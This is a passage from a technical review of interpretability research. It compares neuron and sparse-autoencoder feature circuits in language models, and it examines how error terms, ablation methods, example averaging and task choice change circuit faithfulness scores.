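*RelP* compares such estimates with the exact effects of replacing activations, using 100 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gain was smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, where the correlation rose from 0.471 to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B is about as large, so a RelP ranking there probably contains mistakes too. Such mistakes do not make the faithfulness scores wrong, because Arora and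 colleagues use RelP only to choose the nodes and then ablate the rest in the original model. They can only make the circuits larger than necessary.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1 and complement faithfulness close to 0. RelP helped SAE features much less. It slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve those built from SAEs on the residual stream. On Pythia-70M too, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients for feature circuits and better for neuron circuits. Part of the features' apparent advantage in earlier work therefore came from a node-finding method that suited features better than neurons.

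Arora and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They were also substantially smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model, but Arora and colleagues don't report by how much. MLP activations performed similarly to SAEs in both models, and in the smaller one it made little difference whether the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. In Llama, the researchers also looked for circuits without paired sentences, using "The parents" alone instead of contrasting it with "The parent". Circuits of MLP neurons were then considerably smaller than those of any alternative, including SAE features.

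However, the 200 neurons in Llama and the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M are not directly comparable. Marks and colleagues ablate attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream together, while a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves the attention blocks running on whatever input reaches them. In "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to carry the grammatical number of "athlete" past "managers" to the end of the clause, which only attention can do. A neuron circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 without explaining that step. Circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs also omit attention, so the comparison within Llama is fair, but neither circuit covers the whole computation.

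The node count also depends on token positions, because a neuron counts as a separate node at each position. In the prepositional-phrase sentences, one neuron in layer 19 is among the top nodes at the subject, at the preposition and at the noun before the verb, so it counts as three nodes. The circuit therefore has fewer distinct neurons than nodes, which makes it easier to understand than one with a different neuron at each node.

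Neuron circuits need far more edges than their small node counts suggest. Unlike Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues also tested the edges. They started with the 1,000 highest-ranking neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and removed the weakest edges. They needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 0.8. The estimates worked best when an edge represented only the direct effect of one neuron on another, without the paths through neurons in between. Even so, a diagram with 100,000 edges is too large for a reader to interpret.

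### Circuits for grammatical acceptability

All of these scores come from one task, in which the model chooses between two forms of a verb in sentences built from a template. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* scores feature circuits on more varied text from CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or unacceptable in their publications. The model is GPT-2 small, with OpenAI's SAEs of 32,768 features per layer.

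The paper's method, CircuitLasso, finds a circuit without intervening on the model. It runs the model on the 8,551 training sentences, averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence, and fits linear regressions that predict each layer's features from those of the layer before. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them toward zero. GPT-2 small does not itself classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, so a last regression predicts acceptability from the final layer's features. The method treats the features with the largest weights in this regression as the important ones and traces them back through the earlier layers.

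A few features dominate the last regression. About 82% of the weights are below 0.01, and the five largest are between 10.5 and 12.3. The largest is for a feature active on words ending in "-self", which makes sense because the collection has many examples like "He said that himself was hungry".

The metric is the probability of "acceptable" minus the probability of "unacceptable", and the formulas for faithfulness and completeness come from Marks and colleagues. The paper compares its circuits with those found by Marks and colleagues' intervention-based method, leaving out the error terms and the SAEs on attention and MLP outputs. It plots the scores against circuit size and describes the two methods as comparable, but gives no numbers for either. In practice, CircuitLasso takes less compute because it needs no backward passes through the model.

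These scores deserve less weight than the agreement scores, partly because they come from the training sentences. The last regression classifies 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of the test sentences. A version with its weights shrunk almost to nothing still gets 69.1% of the test sentences right, presumably because most sentences in CoLA are acceptable. Much of the behavior that the circuits reproduce is therefore probably overfitting. The agreement experiments avoid this by scoring on held-out sentences.

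The second concerns edges, which CircuitLasso ablates by setting their weights to zero. The paper reports that a small subset of edges governs the prediction. But this ablation changes only the regression, which is a linear approximation of the model, and cutting the same connections in GPT-2 small might have a different effect. The paper also has no neuron circuits for CoLA, so it provides no evidence on whether features do better than neurons.

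### The case for features

The case for features over neurons is stronger when it rests on how much a person can learn from a circuit, which can differ even between circuits of the same size and faithfulness. Raters found random features easier to interpret than random neurons, and features in the agreement circuits easier to interpret than random features. But the neurons they rated were not limited to MLP activations, so the ratings are weaker evidence about MLP activations than they seem.

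Marks and colleagues also tested whether interpretable features have a practical use. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession match perfectly in this training data, the classifier can succeed by recognizing gender. In a procedure they call SHIFT, they found a feature circuit for the classifier, inspected each of its 67 features, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. SHIFT needs no labeled examples of female professors or male nurses, but a person must be able to recognize which units relate to gender.

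They tested the classifiers on biographies drawn equally from all four groups. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the profession, the percentage that matched the gender (ideally 50), and the accuracy for the group with the worst results.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
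| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable, so they could not judge which to ablate. Instead, they used balanced data, which SHIFT did not have, to find and ablate the 55 neurons that contributed most to recognizing gender. Even with this advantage, ablating neurons did much worse than SHIFT. Having a person choose which features to ablate, as SHIFT does, also did better than choosing features automatically in the same way, at least for the worst group.

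The SHIFT result is the best evidence that a feature circuit can be useful beyond its scores. But the neuron baseline again counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, so it is unknown how MLP activations alone would have done. The result also looks weaker in a larger model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports that in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, SHIFT without retraining reached an accuracy of 72.8% for the profession and 43.7% for the worst group. Concept bottleneck probing, which uses a list of concepts and no SAE, reached 90.1% and 86.8%. With retraining, SHIFT did better than concept bottleneck probing, at 94.2% and 92.4%.

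### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons before they train a dictionary. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no error term. Avoiding the extra training matters most to researchers who want to follow a circuit through a model's training, because activations change between checkpoints and a dictionary may no longer fit them. Without an error term, all of the effect in a neuron circuit belongs to units that researchers can at least inspect.

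Features also have defects that the agreement scores do not reflect. A larger dictionary often splits one concept into several narrower features. A general feature can also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature has absorbed them. For example, a feature for plural nouns may not activate on a few particular plurals. Both problems make a feature's label less reliable than its strongest examples suggest.

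Arora and colleagues also object to how others have tested neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, they selected the neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues point out that the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of tracing the same graph with gradients through the neurons. This complaint is reasonable, given how the agreement results changed once someone tried a better baseline.

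Their evidence that neurons can also be readable is less systematic. They traced 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron, whose automatic description links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a consistent role: scaling its activation to between 0 and 2 times the normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions for the diagram.

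They also examined the neurons of a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). The neurons' layout across layers and tokens made sense. At the subject and the preposition, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and related to the noun's number. At the last noun before the verb, they were in the final layers and related to the verb's form. One neuron in layer 17, which is active on plural nouns in several languages, was especially easy to interpret.

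Other neurons in the same circuit are harder to name. One in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The neuron with the highest score at the subject has an automatic description about the token "podem", a plural form of "can" in Portuguese. That description makes sense to someone who already suspects that the neuron is about number, but Arora and colleagues had to go back to the examples to find that the neuron's negative activations occur on plural subjects in English.

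They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe neurons. SAEs were meant to solve that problem, and the agreement scores do not measure how far they solve it. Having raters compare MLP activations with SAE features from equally faithful circuits in the same model would settle most of this disagreement, but raters have not yet made that comparison.

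## What happens when error terms are kept, removed or held fixed

A researcher can score a neuron circuit just by ablating neurons, but scoring a feature circuit also requires deciding whether to keep, remove or hold fixed the error terms during the ablation. This decision can considerably change both faithfulness and complement faithfulness, even if the list of features stays the same.

### A toy with four dictionaries

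Suppose a model carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb through the residual streams of four layers, each with its own SAE. The signal is 1 when the model has all the information about the number and 0 when it has none, and task performance equals the signal that reaches the end. In each layer, one number feature captures 90% of the incoming signal, and the error term holds the other 10%. The proposed circuit consists of these four features.

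Marks and colleagues use a threshold to choose which features and error nodes to include in the circuit, and they set every node outside it to its average value. In the toy example, a circuit that includes all four error nodes passes on the whole signal, so its faithfulness is 1. If all four fall just below the threshold, the circuit loses a tenth of the remaining signal in each layer, and its faithfulness is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

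A second option is to keep all error terms running in both tests, however small their effect. The errors add information both when the circuit runs alone and when it is removed, so both scores tend to rise. This makes the faithfulness test easier to pass and the removal test harder. In the toy, the features and errors together have a faithfulness of 1. When the evaluator ablates the four features, the first error term still passes on a signal of 0.1. But the next layer's dictionary turns 90% of that into its own number feature, which is also ablated, and only 0.0001 is left after four layers.

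Ablating all error terms in both tests has the opposite effect, since only features can then carry information about the sentence. Even a circuit with every feature in the model no longer has a faithfulness of 1. In the toy its faithfulness is 0.66, and this ceiling depends on the dictionaries, not on the choice of circuit. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.6 would recover about 91% of the faithfulness that all the features together achieve.

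One can also ablate only the errors of the attention and MLP outputs, each of which affects only what that one block adds to the residual stream. If one MLP supplies a fifth of the signal and its dictionary captures 90% of that fifth, ablating its error removes 2% of the signal. If a residual-stream dictionary also captures 90%, ablating its error removes a tenth of all the signal accumulated up to that layer.

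Finally, the evaluator can hold the errors fixed by running the model on the unaltered sentence, storing every error term, and inserting the stored vectors during the ablation. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues rely on fixed errors.

The table gives the toy's scores, with the empty circuit's performance taken as 0.

| Error terms | Faithfulness | Complement faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
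| All pass the threshold and join the circuit | 1 | 0 |
| All miss the threshold | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| Kept running in both tests | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Ablated in both tests | 0.66 | 0 |
| Fixed at their clean values in both tests | 1 | 0.1 |

The features are identical in all five rows. Keeping the errors improves the faithfulness score, and ablating them improves the removal score. A paper that keeps them for the first test and ablates them for the second would get the better score on both. This happens automatically when the errors pass the threshold.

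### How a fixed error can give away the answer

A running error term is recomputed from the activation that reaches it. If an earlier ablation has erased whether the subject is singular or plural, the later activations lack that information, and so do their error terms. A fixed error term comes from a run without the ablation, so it brings some information about the original answer back into the model after the ablation has removed it.

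In the toy, ablating all four number features leaves 0.1 of the signal when the errors are fixed, a thousand times as much as when they are running. The gap is also large when only the first layer's number feature is ablated and the other features run. With running errors, 0.1 of the signal survives the first layer and nothing is added later. With fixed errors, each of the three later layers adds back 0.1, and the signal rises from 0.1 to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34. A deeper model has more layers that can add signal back this way.

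A model may still choose the correct verb with a tenth of its original log probability difference between the correct and the wrong verb. Suppose this difference is 3.2 in the full model and 0 when every node is ablated. A tenth of it is 0.32, which still makes the correct verb about 1.4 times as likely as the wrong one. If the researcher counts correct answers instead of measuring the difference, the model will seem to do the task perfectly without any of the circuit's features.

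The choice of m(∅), the performance of the empty circuit, can hide the error terms' contribution. If the errors stay fixed in that run too, m(∅) in the toy example is 0.1 instead of 0. Faithfulness is then (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1 and complement faithfulness is (0.1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0. Both scores are perfect, although a tenth of the performance comes from the error terms. It is reasonable to measure how well the circuit accounts for what the features do, as these scores now do, but this differs from the share of the model's behavior that the circuit explains.

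Fixing the errors still has advantages. Ablation produces activations unlike those in the SAE's training data, and the SAE may reconstruct them badly, so recomputed errors can become large for reasons unrelated to the task. With fixed errors, any change in the output comes from the features. The evaluator should also report how well the model does with all features ablated and only the errors left.

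Researchers can also leave error terms out of the list of nodes, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* does to compare two methods fairly. But an error term that is not a node may still be part of the activation. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, x = (3.0, 0.9), b = (0.1, 0.2), v₁ = (1, 0) with activation 2, and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with activation 1. One way to set the first feature to zero is to subtract its contribution from x, which gives (1.0, 0.9). Another is to rebuild the activation from b and the remaining feature, which gives (0.7, 1.0). The results differ by the error term, (0.3, −0.1), because subtracting keeps it and rebuilding removes it.

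### One error node is a whole vector

Node counts for circuits in Pythia-70M are hard to interpret because each error term counts as one node, although it is a vector of 512 numbers. With three SAEs per layer, there are twelve error vectors per token from layer 2 onward, or 72 for "The athlete that the managers like" if each word is one token. A circuit that contained all 72 and no features would be smaller than the 100 nodes that recover most of the model's performance, but it would consist of 36,864 unlabeled numbers. A 100-node circuit could also consist entirely of readable features, so error nodes are no more comparable with features than they are with neurons.

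Thresholds also select error terms differently from features, because an error term is a vector. Suppose one part of an error term raises the metric by 0.80 and another part lowers it by 0.75. The net effect is 0.05, so the error term misses a threshold of 0.1, although two features with the same separate effects would both pass. An error term may also pass because of one useful direction, which adds the other 511 directions to the circuit too. The circuit's score then includes anything those directions contribute during the ablation, when the activations differ from those used to estimate the indirect effect.

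A more informative report would give the number of features, the number of error nodes and each group's share of the total effect. Marks and colleagues draw features and errors with different shapes in their diagrams and use darker shading for larger effects, which shows where a circuit depends on errors. They also report an impression, without a systematic comparison, that circuits built from better SAEs generally have a smaller share of the total effect in error nodes. They suggest that this share could serve as a measure of SAE quality.

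### Removing the errors in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues found that removing only the attention and MLP errors from their agreement circuits did some damage. Removing the residual-stream errors as well did much more damage and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach. Adding more features does not make up for this, as one would expect if the dictionaries limit how faithful a circuit can be.

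The location of the errors explains much of the difference. Later layers receive everything earlier layers compute through the residual stream, so a residual-stream SAE without its error term is a bottleneck for the whole model. From layer 2 onward there are four such bottlenecks in a row, and their losses compound. The errors on attention and MLP outputs cover only what those components add to the residual stream at that layer.

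It is less clear from the lost performance what the errors contain. They may contain information about the subject's number that no feature has. But a model running on reconstructions alone could also fail because its activations are slightly wrong in many ways at once, which would hurt it on almost any task. The indirect effect separates these explanations better, since the two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number. An error node with a large indirect effect must contain something related to number, or to words that depend on it. An error node that has little indirect effect but hurts performance when ablated is more likely to support the model's processing in general.

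The removal test seems to suggest the opposite. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating a few nodes, even with all SAE errors left in place. The errors may still contribute to the task, though, because in these circuits they depend on earlier nodes, so ablating an early number feature also removes the number from the later errors. Similarly, removing the toy's features leaves almost no performance, but ablating its errors reduces performance by a third. Both results are possible when features and errors lie on the same path and each depends on the other.

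The removal result rules out a second, independent route from the input to the verb that runs entirely through error terms, because the model would still have done the task if such a route existed. With fixed errors, the same test would have been harder to pass, and a pass would have shown that the stored errors contained little information about the verb.

*RelP* repeats the error-removal experiment and reports matching results. When the attention and MLP errors were removed, features ranked by the paper's own method gave more faithful circuits than those ranked by integrated gradients. The two methods were otherwise about equal for feature circuits. One possible reason is that error nodes hide a poor choice of features. If an important feature is missing, an error vector later in the model may still contain enough of its signal to keep the score unchanged.

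Marks and colleagues score their circuits from layer 2 onward, so the errors of the first two layers run normally in every condition. This could matter because errors may do more damage in some layers than in others. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and measured the change in how well the model predicts ordinary text. They averaged the absolute changes across passages, so that passages where the reconstruction helps cannot cancel those where it hurts. In Llama-3-8B, replacing later layers changed predictions less because their SAEs reconstructed the activation more accurately and the rest of the model amplified the remaining error less. In GPT-2 Small, depth made much less difference. We therefore can't assume that early errors would be the worst in Pythia-70M, but leaving them untested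 may make the circuits look better than they are.

### What the errors contain

SAE errors are far from random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B from the SAEs' input activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text and tested the regressions on the rest.

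The best linear regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The error vector itself was harder to predict, with 15–72% of its variance explained depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

It makes sense that some of the error is linear. If a dictionary has no feature for coffee shops, the error includes the part of the activation along the coffee shop direction, which a linear map can read off. Shrinkage could also explain it. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too small, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs, and a regression could correct this by adding back a small multiple of the activation. If that were all it did, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5, so the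 regression does more than undo the shrinkage.

Larger dictionaries mainly reduce the linear part of the error. In an invented example, a small SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained, of which 10 points are linear error and 15 are nonlinear. A larger SAE leaves 20% unexplained, with 5 points linear and 15 nonlinear. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part was likewise roughly constant over dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features per token stayed the same. In some other layers it fell a little as dictionaries grew, though there were few SAEs to judge by. It also shrank when the SAEs used more features at once, but that makes each activation harder to read.

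If the pattern continues, some of the error will remain no matter how large the dictionary is. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to check whether the nonlinear part is different in kind. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. These differences are real but modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features.

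Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction plus only one part of the error, and each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error is therefore not harmless noise. The test used ordinary text, however, and a particular task could rely almost entirely on one part. The effect of a larger dictionary on that task's circuit scores would then depend heavily on which part it was.

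The errors also concentrate on particular tokens. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do, so the errors of a small SAE predict those of a much larger one well. If the important token in a task is one of these, using a larger dictionary may help less than the average improvement suggests.

SAE errors appear to do about as much damage as other meaningful changes of their size, although there has been some dispute about whether they are unusually harmful. According to the review by Engels and colleagues, an early experiment found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The gap disappeared in later experiments that moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. This is a better comparison because that difference is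 made of things the model represents, while most directions in such a large space correspond to little that it represents. An error with 5% of the variance can therefore matter more to a circuit than 5% noise would.

An error term could also contain a computation the model has not yet finished. If several layers build one feature together, an SAE on the residual stream between them receives only a partial result, which may not match any feature in its dictionary and so would remain in the error until a later layer completes it. One could test this by ablating the errors of the middle layers and restoring a few later features to their clean values. If performance didn't recover, the errors would have to affect it through something other than those features. A recovery would be harder to interpret, because the restored features might contain the answer whether or not the errors had helped to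 compute them.

### Attempts to shrink the errors

The simplest approach is to keep the dictionary and choose the active features more carefully. Engels and colleagues did this with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that picks the features for each activation one by one instead of using the SAE's encoder. It lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

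They had more success predicting the error from the outputs of other SAEs earlier in the model. In Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output each explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6–10% of the total error, leaving at least 90% of the total unexplained. Engels and colleagues think this may be immediately useful for circuit analysis, because a researcher could assign the explained part of an error node to features in earlier SAEs.

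Another approach is to train the SAE on the kind of text the circuit is about. Scaling a general dictionary until it covers rare concepts can be impractical. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features. The paper instead starts with a few examples of the topic, retrieves similar text from the model's training data, and continues training a general SAE on it. The resulting SAEs covered more of the rare words in physics papers than SAEs whose extra training used general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of general SAEs, and a larger fraction of the error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that specialization picks up missing features and that the remaining error is hard for SAEs to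 represent.

SAEs with smaller reconstruction error do not always have better features. *Tree SAE* (2026) compares several SAE designs, and the one with the best reconstructions, which selects features by matching pursuit, has the least interpretable features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs with some of their components frozen at random values. Some of these SAEs reconstruct activations as well as fully trained ones, and their features are nearly as interpretable by an automated test. One could presumably use such SAEs to build feature circuits with few error nodes, but the small error would not show that the model uses those features.

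How much smaller errors change a circuit's score depends on how the evaluator treats them. If each SAE in the toy example captured 95% of the signal instead of 90%, faithfulness with the errors ablated would be 0.81 instead of 0.66. With the errors kept in the circuit, faithfulness would be 1 in both cases. A researcher who wants to know whether a new SAE design makes circuits more complete should therefore compare the curves without error nodes.

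Muhamed and colleagues came closest to such a test on a real task when they used specialized SAEs in SHIFT, the method for removing gender from a classifier of professions. They started from five biographies, retrieved 8 million tokens of related text, and continued training every SAE for Pythia-70M on it. They automatically chose which features to ablate, using balanced data, and report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the worst group. This suggests that the new features separate gender from profession better. But SHIFT measures how well the edited classifier works, and an edit can succeed while much of the classifier's behavior still passes through error terms.

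## How the scores change with the ablation method, the examples and the task

Even when the treatment of error terms is fixed, a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, which examples they average over, and which task those examples represent. Most of the evidence about the ablation method comes from circuits of attention heads, which have no error terms to complicate the comparison.

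### Small changes in the ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. A researcher chooses the units of the circuit (heads, neurons or features), whether to ablate those units or the connections between them, the replacement value, and the token positions. They also choose whether to damage a run on the normal input or repair a run on an altered one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Among seven published circuit studies, no two made the same six choices.

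Miller and colleagues then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task, which had originally scored 87%. The original score used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that contain three different names, so that no name is the right answer. Each token position had its own average, computed from about seven sentences per template.

Using the value from a single three-name sentence instead of the average lowered the score. So did ablating at every token position, without distinguishing between positions as the circuit does. Ablating a head sends the replacement value to every later part of the model, while ablating one connection sends it to only one later head. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, even though ablating all the connections outside the circuit should be the stricter test, since it also cuts any links between circuit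 heads that the circuit leaves out. The score may have risen because some of these links work against the right name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so ablating connections by position is the closest test of their claim, and its median score was well above 100%.

The score also depends on whether the logit gaps are averaged before or after taking the ratio. If the model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both, averaging the gaps first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Calculating the ratio for each prompt first gives 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with this second method on the real circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent because the model barely prefers the right name on them, which makes the denominator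 tiny.

The scores also varied between prompts under the same method. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the average score is a poor guide to any single prompt. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and they kept rising as more sentences went into the average used for ablation.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is correct, because the method determines part of the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit is known. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are an "x". To compute this, an attention head needs the characters' positions, which it gets through a connection from the input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under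 resample ablation, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input.

An earlier study judged three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and compared them with the resample-ablation circuit instead. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

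By the same reasoning, a feature circuit tested with mean ablation over agreement sentences can leave out whatever makes the model expect a verb. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if a name circuit should include the step of predicting that a name comes next.

### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement value can add information as well as remove it. Miller and colleagues also examined a task in which Pythia-2.8B completes sentences about whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With every node set to its average, the model is right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With every node set to its value for an athlete from a different sport, it is never right, because it gives the other athlete's sport.

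Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the node contained about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one, or has to combine signals that never occurred together in training. They argue that a measure of a node's importance should count only deletion. Their method, optimal ablation, sets the node to the constant

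a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task

where M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the node set to a, and L measures the difference between the two.

No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage than the best constant, a*. The damage from a randomly drawn value is the average damage over the constants it might turn out to be, and a* does at most that much. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they do at least as much damage as a*. Any extra damage they do must be spoofing, because a* removes just as much information about the input without doing that damage.

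For the median head or MLP block on the name task, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, about two thirds of the typical effect of mean ablation is spoofing.

Circuits also look better under optimal ablation. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for the best circuits with 1,000 connections. The circuits they found with optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than those found with mean ablation and 88% lower than those found with resample ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compares better with circuits found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that a search found had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other methods the search found smaller circuits with a loss 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favor of their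 method, since people who study a model closely have probably found the important parts.

But Li and Janson fit the constants to the task, so the score measures the circuit and the fitted constants together. The constants cannot depend on the input, but they can supply whatever the correct answers have in common. The best constants also change with the circuit, which makes the method impractical for searches that test connections one at a time.

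When a feature circuit does badly without its error terms, optimal ablation could help show whether it lacks information or only suffers from slightly wrong activations. Replacing each error term with the constant that hurts performance least would remove the term's information with as little other disruption as possible. If the circuit still did badly, the error terms would very likely contain information that the task needs.

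### Counterfactual ablation in the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues chose counterfactual ablation for their benchmark. Each prompt has a fixed partner, and every node outside the circuit takes the value it has on that partner, so nodes only take values that the model actually produces. Li and Janson consider this the best of the older methods when the partner is well chosen, because the two prompts share most of their words and the model seldom receives contradictory signals. But the replacement value depends on the input, so it can carry information about that input, and researchers have to design suitable partners for every task.

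The choice of partner prompt also changes what the circuit has to explain. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a name prompt whose partner contains a random name. The circuit then has to explain only why the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is easier than explaining how the model produces the right name.

A circuit can score poorly when researchers find it with one ablation and score it with another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition based on the benchmark. Its results include edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to connections, with three ablations. The first three columns of the table give the CMD, the distance of the faithfulness curve from 1. The ideal CMD is 0, and random circuits score 0.72 to 0.75. All the CMD scores use counterfactual ablation. The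 last column gives the probability that the method ranks a connection inside a known circuit above one outside it, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit.

| Ablation used to find the circuit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Color questions, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
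| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Searching with counterfactual ablation gives the best CMD in all three columns, as expected when the scoring also uses it, but it comes last on the known circuit. The differences on the known circuit are small and come from a single model, so they are weak evidence against counterfactual ablation. Still, a good CMD partly reflects a match between the ablations used for search and scoring.

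The task matters even more. In Llama 3.1 8B, a method based on integrated gradients gets a CMD of 0.01 on the name task and 0.00 on arithmetic. It gets 0.13 on multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, 0.30 on the easy set of school science questions and 0.37 on the hard set. Random circuits get about 0.74 on every task. Most faithfulness scores for feature circuits come from subject-verb agreement, which is much more like the name task than the science questions.

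A connection can help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so one team in the competition repeatedly resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose score did not keep the same sign. Together with two changes in how the team selected the remaining connections, this gave the best or nearly the best CMD on most tasks. Color questions in Llama were an exception, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 to 0.16 for ordinary methods. Dropping unstable connections makes sense if the instability is noise, but not if the model uses different parts on different examples.

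### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani measured how much the important parts of a model differ between examples. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, the name task, the color questions and the two sets of science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3. They had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 others to test them. The nodes were either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons.

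Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the examples, but Li and Subramani first build a separate circuit for each example from the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task circuit then consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these example circuits. (They also tried other percentages.) They measure three things, all with zero ablation:

- Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over examples. If an example's circuit has 1,000 nodes and 220 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 22%.
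- Necessity is (accuracy with a control set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the full model. With accuracies of 76%, 30% and 80%, it is 46 / 80 ≈ 0.58.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task by ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If these losses are 60 and 30 points, the gap is 30 points.

The control set is a random selection of nodes from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of node types as the circuit. It is a useful addition to the usual removal test because ablating many nodes damages a model whichever nodes they are, and this damage alone can bring complement faithfulness close to 0.

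Circuits of whole components were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Median reuse was 88.6%, and the mean specificity gap was only 0.7 points, so ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task. A component circuit can therefore be necessary for a task because its components are necessary for almost everything the model does.

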